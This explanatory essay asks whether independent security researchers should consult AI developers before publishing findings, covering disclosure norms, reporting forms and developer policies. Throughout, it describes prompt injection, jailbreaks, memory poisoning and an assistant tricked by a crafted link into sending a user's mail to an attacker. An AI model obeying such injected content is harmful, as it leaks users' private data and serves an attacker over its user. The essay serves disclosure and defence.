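# Should independent security studies of AI products consult the developer?

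## What independent security studies are, and the ways a developer can be involved

An independent security study of an AI product is an outsider's attempt to find out how someone could make the product leak private data, obey an attacker, or help with something its developer has forbidden. Academics, security firms, non-profits and hobbyists conduct these studies on chatbots, coding agents and the assistants in office software. They disagree about how involved the developer should be before a study is published. Some think researchers should consult the developer first, some would publish without asking, and others think the best studies come from people the developer has given inside access.

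A researcher with an ordinary subscription to an AI assistant that can read its user's email might find that when the user clicks a link she has crafted, the assistant sends parts of the mailbox to a server she controls. She could write to the company that sells the assistant and wait. A different company may have made the underlying language model, and rival assistants may have the same weakness, so perhaps she should write to all of them. She could also publish her findings, which would warn users but show attackers the method at the same time. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described a similar case in August 2026. The security firm Varonis had found a chain of flaws that let Microsoft's assistant leak sensitive data through malicious links and false entries planted in its persistent memory. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers.

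### What a study looks for, and what an outsider can see

The developer is the company or group that makes the product under study. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets a system violate a policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. The term is deliberately broad and includes the "vulnerability" of software security. A flaw differs from an "incident", which is an event that has already done harm. A security study looks for flaws and reports the conditions under which they appear. A study is unaffiliated when the researcher has no money, contract, special access or permission from the developer.

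Unaffiliated researchers nearly always do black-box testing, in which they send inputs through the product's public interface and observe the outputs. In white-box testing, testers can also see the code, the servers, the logs or the model's internals.

Black-box studies can reveal more than the name suggests. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, in the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), reports that the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of decoy credentials. Strangers then opened the addresses and used the credentials, so Dragos knew that prompts had got out. The use of a decoy does not by itself identify the machine or employee at fault, and the method usually gives good evidence that something happened but weaker evidence of why. *Audits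 Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible even where the developer refuses access to the model.

A weakness of white-box access is that the outsider depends on what the developer hands over, which may be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the example of a record that a logging tool cut off at a size limit. The record's digital signature is valid but covers only the part that was kept.

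With either method, a study can test the model alone or the whole product, including its filters, tools and users. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most adversarial testing of AI covers only the model. They also note that "AI red teaming" typically means testing with the developer's collaboration, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean an independent study.

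### The ladder of contact

Consultation here means any contact with the developer about a study before publication. It takes at least six forms, each giving the developer more control than the last.

| Form of contact | What the developer learns | What it can change | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing until the public does | Nothing before publication | The chance of a correction or a fix before anyone reads the study |
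| Advance notice of a flaw | The technical details of the flaw | The product | Time, for the length of the embargo (the period between private report and publication) |
| Request for comment | The main claims | Its own reply, which appears with the study | Surprise, and some space |
| Fact check | The findings or the draft | Only what the author agrees is an error | Surprise, and the time it takes to answer objections |
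| Access agreement with redactions | The plan of the study and its full results | Passages that the contract lets it remove | Freedom to publish everything she saw |
| Prior approval | Everything | Everything, including whether the text appears | The decision to publish |

Researchers who don't contact the developer may still withhold some details. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards, against commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author notified none of the three companies, reasoning that the general techniques were already in the literature and that the study had found no new technical vulnerability, but left the exact attack prompts out of the paper.

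Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, practices the simplest form of advance notice. It sends the developer a detailed technical description of the flaw and a publication date (Project Zero, 2019), but gives the developer no say in the write-up.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, set a precedent for asking developers to comment. CERT/CC (2000) promised to ask developers for their response to serious problems, and not to withhold a response merely because it contradicted CERT/CC's own assessment. This let developers add their view without editing anyone else's.

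A fact check involves the developer more, because it sees the findings or the draft text before publication and can object to anything it thinks is wrong. The author can still disagree, so in principle she gives up little, but a hostile company also gets time to prepare a rebuttal or a lawyer's letter.

An access agreement lets a study draw on the developer's internal information, but its findings are shared less openly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while the public might see a summarised or redacted version.

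Some bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders for the flaws they find, require the developer's approval before disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote the terms of two in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Under Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons of mass destruction, participants may not disclose their findings, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's terms put all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also runs a channel for jailbreaks that elicit help with cyberattacks, where anyone may report without such an agreement, publish once the two sides have settled the timing, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic thus requires prior approval for the first kind of jailbreak and advance notice for the second. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference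 to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk.

A study can use some of the six forms and skip others. A researcher may give three months' notice of a flaw and never show a draft, or ask for comment on a study that contains no fixable flaw. Advance notice concerns the product, while a request for comment or a fact check concerns the text, so a good argument for one kind of involvement may not support the other.

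### What "independent" can mean

People mostly call a study independent when the developer did not pay for it. But a researcher can also be independent in her access, her choice of method and her control of the text. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence mainly as evaluators' ability to choose methods, interpret results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

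Studies are often independent of the developer in some ways but not in others. A bounty hunter under a non-disclosure agreement cannot publish, even if she draws no salary and devises her own attacks. The subscriber with the leaking email assistant controls her method and her text, but she can observe only the product's outward behaviour. She also depends on the developer to keep her account open, since probing for harmful outputs can breach its terms of use. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to pursue researchers who follow stated rules of good faith, would reduce that dependence. Project Zero's staff report flaws in Chrome or Android through the same procedure as any outsider, which protects the process, but they are still Google employees paid by the company.

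Adan and colleagues describe a case from a joint exercise that government AI safety institutes held in 2025. Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. The published record does not show that Kenya ran the models. Of the twelve African evaluation projects that the paper examines, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent.

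*Who Audits Whom* ranks auditors by who controls them. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team under the same management, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. Most third-party audits of algorithms today are of this third kind. The highest rank goes to an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and whom someone other than the audited company appoints and pays. Evaluators have also begun to write minimum conditions for their own independence, such as control over the scope and presentation of results.

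The same paper raises a newer kind of dependence, which matters once the auditor is itself an AI system. If product and auditor rest on the same underlying model, they may share blind spots. Let the product's own checks miss a fault with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, let the auditor miss it with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, and let ρ be the correlation between the two misses. The chance that both miss it is

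*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)).

If a developer and an auditor each miss one fault in ten and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults will get past both. That rises to 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. An auditor with no financial tie to the developer could therefore still be a poor second opinion if it tends to miss the same faults.

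### Where the norm came from

The custom of telling the developer first is older than AI products. According to Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, the norm in the early years of computer networks was to tell only the developer about a flaw. CERT, which began work in 1988, collected reports of flaws, verified them, alerted developers and published once a fix existed. Because publication waited for a fix, developers had little reason to hurry. Some threatened or smeared researchers, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Advance notice is close to prior approval when the embargo has no end date, because the developer can block publication by never releasing a fix.

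CERT had defenders such as Vixie (1994), who wrote in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, that telling developers of a hole before everyone else was a good service. But Bugtraq, which started in 1993, was the home of the opposite movement, full disclosure, whose members published the details of flaws. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, argued that the honest finder is often not the first, and that attackers may have known of a flaw for months before the developer hears of it. Rauch also insisted that full disclosure was compatible with notifying the developer. Bugtraq encouraged its posters to write to the developer first, and many did. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, trace how the hackers of the 1990s became employable professionals, partly by negotiating these practices.

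The settlement that followed is called coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately, allow time for a fix, then publish. A fixed date made it workable. From October 2000, CERT/CC published flaws 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch existed, sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the remedy meant changing a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the 45-day period. After a Microsoft manager called the publication of flaws "information anarchy", Schneier sided with publication but wanted researchers to give the developer a date a few weeks off and then keep to it. CERT/CC published a handbook for the practice, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, in 2017.

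Project Zero's researchers had let developers decide when flaws could be published for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team adopted a 90-day deadline. In recent years it allowed up to 90 days for the fix and then 30 more for users to install it. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will now publish 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, with few exceptions. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich's reason is that attackers with language models find the same flaws sooner and can work back from a patch to an attack almost at once. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products that once yielded a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will still track whether a fix works, but the result will not change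 when it publishes.

### How AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs

These practices developed around bugs that typically sit in one program, behave the same way each time, and go away when the developer ships a corrected version, but many AI flaws have none of these traits.

AI models behave probabilistically, so a prompt that draws out private data in three tries out of ten may fail when the developer's engineer tries it twice, and that failure proves very little. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop it held with Stanford, MIT and Princeton in October 2024 that both the harm and the mechanism behind it are hard to pin down, and therefore hard to mitigate (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). A useful report has to be more exact than a traditional one. Developers told Longpre and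 colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most reporting forms collect little more than the model's name.

One attack can also work on many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal, and they found that whoever discovers one is left to tell everyone affected. They compared twelve reporting systems, whose forms have between seven and 53 fields. Eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations. A researcher who has signed one developer's non-disclosure agreement may not know whether she is allowed to warn another developer.

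Some flaws may also have no patch. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, holds that nobody can prevent jailbreaks completely, though they can be made rarer and less harmful. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across disciplines and do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that, since some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, because a company may block one jailbreak in days and still be vulnerable to jailbreaking in general. The leak in Copilot got an ordinary fix. But when no fix is expected, researchers cannot usefully be told to wait for one, because the embargo would have no natural end.

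Finally, developers disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI developers' disclosure policies and found that 36% of the companies had no reporting channel at all. Another 44%, mostly companies selling generative AI applications, had policies that did not mention AI reports. Only 17% specified which AI problems they would accept. Prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or an email is written to look like an instruction to the assistant, was in scope 71% of the time, compared with 91% for vulnerabilities defined by the security goal they break. A developer might therefore tell the researcher with the leaking mailbox that the behavior she reported in good faith is a feature.

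These differences can be overstated. At the same workshop, Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, said that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's AI security response team estimated that ordinary secure development would have removed about half of the AI vulnerabilities she had seen. The old rules should fit that half fairly well.

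For the rest, even an expert had little guidance in 2024. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had started out as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems, and that trade had rules about whom to tell and when. With AI models, Carlini told the workshop, the process was as ad hoc as writing the paper and putting it online. When other companies had built a flawed model into their products, it was unclear whether to tell only the model's developer or those companies too. Carlini wished for better norms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for a proper system for reporting flaws, and *FLARE-AI*, a single form that can send one report to several developers and coordinators, followed in 2026. Its makers say that researchers still came to them asking where to report flaws in several companies' models, and that the answer was often several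 places, each with a different form.

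## The case for consulting the developer first

Researchers who ask where to send a report have already decided that the developer should hear about the flaw, mainly because only the developer can change the product. The researcher with the leaking email assistant can warn users to switch it off, but most of the people at risk will never read her warning. Longpre and Appel say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers either report the flaws they find to nobody, so companies can't fix them, or tell only one developer when a flaw affects several.

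A developer may also be able to show that a finding is mistaken. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make some errors. A report that a spam filter let one email through is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may call for nothing more than fresh training data. A report of an easy way to get past the filter is more useful. Reports of bias are even harder to judge, because the person reporting may have drawn an unrepresentative sample. Showing this takes a full view of the model's performance, which developers usually have and outsiders usually lack. This is a reason to let the developer check the findings rather than just notify it of a flaw. However, Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company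 can verify.

Consulting the developer early also gives its engineers a chance to confirm a flaw while it still exists. Most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, and users often cannot tell which version they are using. Once the developer has changed the model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the flaw. If the engineers have already confirmed it, the company will find it hard to dismiss the study later. However, a developer could use the warning to repair the flaw quietly and then deny it existed, so careful researchers save dated outputs before contacting anyone.

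Private reporting can protect the researcher too. Cattell and colleagues write that coordinated disclosure shows good faith and helps researchers avoid legal conflict.

### Notice in return for protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, from March 2025, is the fullest statement of this position. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the bug-bounty companies Bugcrowd and HackerOne. They included people who receive reports as well as people who send them, though their involvement doesn't commit their employers to anything.

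Under the proposal, researchers should avoid harming real users, protect privacy and test only the systems that the developer has opened to testing. They should also describe each flaw in a standard report and give the developer a chance to mitigate it before they publish. Developers should offer a safe harbour that protects researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the developer's rules for testing. Longpre and Appel explain that terms of use often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, could deter people from looking for flaws.

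Developers should also run a disclosure programme with a published policy and a reporting interface. The interface should accept anonymous reports and let the reporter stay in touch while engineers reproduce and repair the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't work well for anonymous reports or for follow-up. The programme should cover safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, and developers could pay bounties for all three.

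Longpre and Appel want researchers to give notice of a flaw by sending a description of it, without having to submit their articles for the developer's approval. They also want a central body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, to pass reports on to everyone affected and, after a delay, to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and decide whether to grant a developer's request for more time.

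Some evaluators have set themselves rules of this kind. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, the non-profit evaluator Transluce generally tells the developer first about a new security vulnerability in a public system, then publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait. It reserves this treatment for problems that people widely agree are undesirable, that attackers could soon exploit, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. For most kinds of troubling behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice, considering whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in the time available and whether secrecy would help the public. News that a chatbot manipulates its users is of little use to attackers and may help customers choose a safer product.

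Transluce may also withhold notice from a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. The leaking mailbox meets all of Transluce's tests for early notice, provided its developer offers safe harbour and has no such record, but much AI research would not.

In July 2026 security agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on disclosure programmes. According to TechInformed, the agencies say that outside researchers can find flaws that a supplier's own tests miss, but that customer-support staff may overlook, undervalue or accidentally disclose their reports. The agencies want software makers to publish a disclosure policy with safe-harbour language (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). Many AI developers still have no channel for such reports, which makes it hard for researchers to consult them.

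### Following one flaw through the process

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The scheme comes from ordinary software, but the researcher with the leaking email assistant could follow it with some changes.

Suppose a researcher finds that a link she made causes an AI assistant to leak mail. She tries the attack 40 times to see how often it works, and it succeeds 12 times. Longpre and Appel recommend including this kind of frequency in reports about a model's outputs. At a 30% success rate, an engineer who tries the attack twice has a 49% chance of seeing no leak. Nine tries would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one.

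The researcher reports the fault to the company that sells the assistant, and perhaps to the maker of the underlying model, because she cannot tell from outside whether the fault lies in the model or in how the assistant handles links. She can also ask a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, to get the report to the right people.

The developer and any coordinator each check the report and decide how urgent it is. The researcher and the developer may disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw, and Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to settle such disputes. Developers would first publish what each model is for and what is outside its scope, and the panel would judge disputes against that. Organisers tried this at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received a description of the model's intent and scope, submitted statistically valid reports, and could take disputes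 to a panel. The trial showed that the procedure can be carried out, though a conference exercise is an easier setting than a dispute with a company about a product it is selling.

The assistant's developer might fix the flaw by stopping the software from sending mail content to unknown addresses. If the weakness is in the model, the developer could retrain it, change its architecture or narrow the product's purpose. CERT/CC assigns the reporter to confirm the fix, which takes more work for a probabilistic system than for ordinary software. If the reporter runs the attack 40 more times and it fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

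**Public awareness.** In CERT/CC's scheme, the researcher, the developer and the coordinator each publish an advisory, so the researcher's own account appears beside the developer's.

The developer of a hosted assistant installs a fix on its own servers, perhaps before anyone has read about the flaw. But other companies may have built the same model into their products, and they may need to update the version they use or change a setting before their customers are safe.

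Those other companies make it much harder to decide whom to consult. Longpre and Appel's list of people who may need a report includes suppliers of data, developers of systems and apps, the services that host or distribute models, and government agencies. No researcher can be expected to know them all, particularly as companies don't always say which model their product uses. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a coordination centre could route reports by tag. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with the name of one of its Llama models, and a government agency to all those tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

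Part of this infrastructure now exists. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, describes a link between FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, and the system that CERT/CC uses to manage software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review each report. If it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that have built the model into their products. They can also add the flaw to the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. McIlvenny, who advised the project, says that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether others share it.

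Telling more companies about a vulnerability makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC advises people reporting one to consider a shorter embargo when many parties are involved, because the chance of a leak grows dramatically with their number. If, hypothetically, each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two recipients and 33% with twenty.

The companies also work at different speeds. If one developer has a fix ready and its rival does not, early publication exposes the rival's customers, while waiting leaves the first developer's customers without the fix. CERT/CC, which has the longest experience of consulting developers, finds merit in both complaints. It adds that coordinators, including CERT/CC itself, sometimes leave a company out of the process when they cannot trust it to cooperate.

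### What the developer needs to know

Besides comparing twelve existing reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, while designing FLARE-AI. Nine worked for AI developers. Some of the others were security researchers, who tried out early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had already found.

Nine of the twelve systems have a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Most therefore treat a private report as compatible with later publication, as supporters of consultation do. Only three systems, those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, accept anonymous reports. The lack of anonymity in the others may be a serious obstacle for a researcher who fears legal threats. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors,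 even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw, so telling one company may protect only its own customers.

The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next.

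Six required fields identify the reporter and the system, classify and describe the flaw, and record its impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often it appears, and whether they have published it or plans to do so. Recipients said they need to know about publication to decide which reports to handle first, but of the existing forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's include that question.

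Longpre and colleagues use the example of Claude to show why engineers need more than a model's name to locate a flaw. Anthropic offers Claude in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. If a flaw appears only in Cursor, the cause may be something Cursor added, and an Anthropic engineer who tests the website might not find it. A flaw may also be present in one version but not the next. Developers also asked for a session identifier, so that they could find the conversation in their logs, and for the reporter's country, since legal obligations vary.

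Recipients of the reports wanted the form to ask for detail, while security researchers warned that a long list of compulsory questions would put people off. Academics added that an outsider often cannot know whether a flaw comes from the training data, the system's hidden instructions or something else. The designers also changed a field's label from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original seemed to make reporters admit to wrongdoing.

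The reporter controls who receives the finished report. She can download it without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not store a copy by default, which also lowers the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs. In their interviews, people on both sides wanted something better, which is encouraging but far from evidence that users are safer.

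### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known early evidence of what happened to an AI product after its developer received notice comes from a study of bias, not security. In Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The services came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Theest photographs showed members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same interfaces as any paying customer. In May 2017, all three services did worst on women with darker skin.

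*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes how the researchers then approached the companies, in a procedure that closely follows coordinated disclosure. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three, with the companies' names removed, and told them when it would become public. The companies had 52 days to respond before *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. When Buolamwini presented the study at a conference later that month, she included IBM's response, with its results for an updated version of its service. None of the companies could change the findings or stop publication.

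On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each service misclassified, and the gap in percentage points between the groups on which it did worst and best.

| Company | In the first study? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
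| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first study had improved, most of all on women with darker skin, for whom error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first study, had results much like those of the other three before that study. Neither made errors on men with lighter skin, but Amazon misclassified nearly a third of women with darker skin.

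The companies probably did not just tune their products to the test, since the researchers had not shared the photographs with any of them. Some tuning remains possible, though, because the published paper contained enough information to reconstruct the set. The improvement was also limited to one narrow task. A US government study in 2019 found that many algorithms for checking whether two photographs show the same person still made far more false matches for African-American and Asian faces than for white ones.

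IBM's own test shows why consulting a developer can help. On a replica of the Gender Shades test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident, while they had counted all of them. Both figures are valid, but IBM's applies to customers who discard doubtful answers, and theirs applies to customers who accept whatever the system returns. Consulting IBM beforehand could have led to a study that reported both. Amazon also objected to outsiders' tests of its face recognition, and the choice of threshold mattered there too.

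The follow-up is weaker evidence for giving notice than it appears from the table. Amazon and Kairos are a poor comparison group because nobody had run the test on them in 2017. They might have started out worse and improved just as quickly, and Raji and Buolamwini draw no conclusion about their rate of progress. The researchers also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its technology, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first study.

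A better comparison group would still not separate the effect of notice from the effect of publicity. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii all received a private warning, and newspapers then named all three. Amazon and Kairos received neither the warning nor the publicity in the first study. No company received only one of the two, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which one prompted the repairs.

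The dates help only a little in separating the effect of the private warning from that of publicity. IBM released its new version 66 days after the warning and two weeks after the newspaper story, so it either began work before the story appeared or worked very fast. But the warning had included a publication date, so IBM may have hurried because it expected publicity. Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days, by which time the results had been public for more than four months. Raji and Buolamwini give more weight to publicity, and to the rivalry created by naming several competitors together, than to the private warning. To separate the effects, researchers would have to test a larger group of companies, warn some privately without publishing, name others without warning, and then test them all again.

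## The case for publishing without consulting

Raji and Buolamwini thought that publicity had done more than the private warning to get the face-recognition services fixed. If so, a researcher could publish without warning the developer, who would still learn of the flaw on the day of publication.

The main argument for publishing without consulting the developer is that users can act on the news without the developer's help. If an email assistant leaks data, its users can disconnect their mailbox, or keep confidential mail out of it, on the day they read about the problem. During an embargo they keep trusting the product, and a company choosing between assistants may sign a contract for the one that leaks.

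A vulnerability exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Secrecy also prevents designers of other systems from learning from the mistake. Hall and colleagues grant that secrecy can make an attacker's work harder, but they think it risky to rely on. They also endorse coordinated disclosure, so their argument supports publishing but doesn't show that researchers should skip notifying the developer first. The case for skipping notice also requires that waiting gains little, which is most plausible for flaws that the developer can't or won't fix.

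The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, acted on roughly this reasoning in 2026. Its *Exploit Brief* describes a weakness in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The researchers believed that no change to the models would remove the weakness. They postponed some experiments so that organisations using the agents could protect themselves quickly. The finding fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, but the researchers told them anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. Researchers can evidently tell a developer about a flaw without agreeing to wait for the developer before publishing.

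### Telling the developer, and letting it edit

Some objections to consultation apply even to a short email. Writing to the developer tells it who the researcher is, and often which account she used. It can then call its lawyers or close the account, which may end the study. Answering its engineers' questions takes time, particularly if several companies sell products with the same flaw. Reporting the flaw may also achieve very little. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes an earlier group of academics who reported an attack on several companies' commercial language models. They got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

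Other objections apply only when the developer has some say over the text. A company that sees a draft may ask the author to call a flaw a "limitation", or to leave out the product's name. An author who hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to agree. Even if she refuses every request, readers can't tell that she did. They wouldn't have this doubt about a study the developer never saw.

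This is a good argument against prior approval. It is weaker against a fact check, because the author can publish the developer's requests along with her answers. It barely applies to advance notice, since engineers can learn how to reproduce a flaw without reading the paper. The argument also addresses only bias, and a study free of the developer's influence can still be wrong.

Developers can also affect a study through its timing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, under which researchers should not reveal a vulnerability, or even its existence, to anyone else without "notice" from the company. Anthropic adds that it fully supports their right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing". A researcher who accepts these terms still controls what she writes, but she shares control over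 when it appears. A delay can matter as much as an edit if users or lawmakers are about to make a decision that the finding bears on.

### Whether anyone will take the report

Consulting a developer also requires having someone to contact. Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, identified 264 developers from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They looked for a way to report flaws to each one by checking the standard file in which websites can publish a security contact, checking the main bug-bounty platforms, and searching the web.

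They found policies or contacts for security reports at 168 of the 264 developers. The other 96 (36%) didn't offer even an email address, though about a quarter of them had a web page describing their security. Only 48 developers had policies that mentioned AI, which is 18% of all the developers and 29% of those with a policy or contact.

The study's figures on which AI flaws developers accept have much smaller denominators because they count only cases where a policy puts a kind of flaw in or out of scope, and most policies do neither. The table shows five kinds. "Hallucination" means that a model presents something false as fact.

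| Kind of flaw | Times mentioned | Times in scope | Share of mentions | In-scope mentions per 100 developers studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% | 3.4 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 3.8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% | 3.8 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1.1 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% | 0.4 |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one mention in seven is 14%. The 71% for prompt injection is a share of 14 mentions, not the share of developers who would accept such a report. The study doesn't show what the majority who didn't mention prompt injection would do.

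The figures can help a researcher decide how to word a report. Ours could describe her discovery as a prompt injection, which policies excluded in four of the 14 mentions, or as a way for a stranger to read a customer's mail. The second is unauthorised access to data, which no policy in the study excluded.

When developers turned AI flaws away, eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google excludes jailbreaks partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. These are sensible reasons not to pay a bounty, but weaker reasons for the researcher to stay quiet, since no fix is coming.

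Piao, Li and Woods sort the 264 developers into three groups, and a researcher who wants to consult would have a different experience with each.

The 46 "proactive" developers (17%) tell researchers how to handle AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, invite reports and explain what they want. Another 29 only add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, did not treat AI problems as eligible security flaws but offered another place to report them, without a reward. A researcher can consult any of these companies, though she may not be paid. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31% of the others.

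She can send a report to the 115 "silent" developers (44%), whose policies don't mention AI, but she can't predict what they will do with it. For 49 of them, a bounty platform hosts the policy, and the platform's form may offer a category for AI flaws even though the developer has never said it will accept them. A silent developer may still act on a report. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor has fixed AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention.

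The 103 "restrictive" developers (39%) consist of 96 without a reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports, though one of the seven, the bank Nubank, says its exclusion is temporary. To consult a developer in this group, a researcher would have to find a sympathetic employee or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to make contact. If that fails, publishing without consulting may be the only way to get the findings to anyone.

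This makes the case for publishing stronger for some products than for others. Only 8% of the companies that provide AI models had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. Someone studying a famous chatbot can nearly always find an address to write to. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and developers were revising them quickly, so the gaps may have narrowed.

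### When the developer calls the behaviour intended

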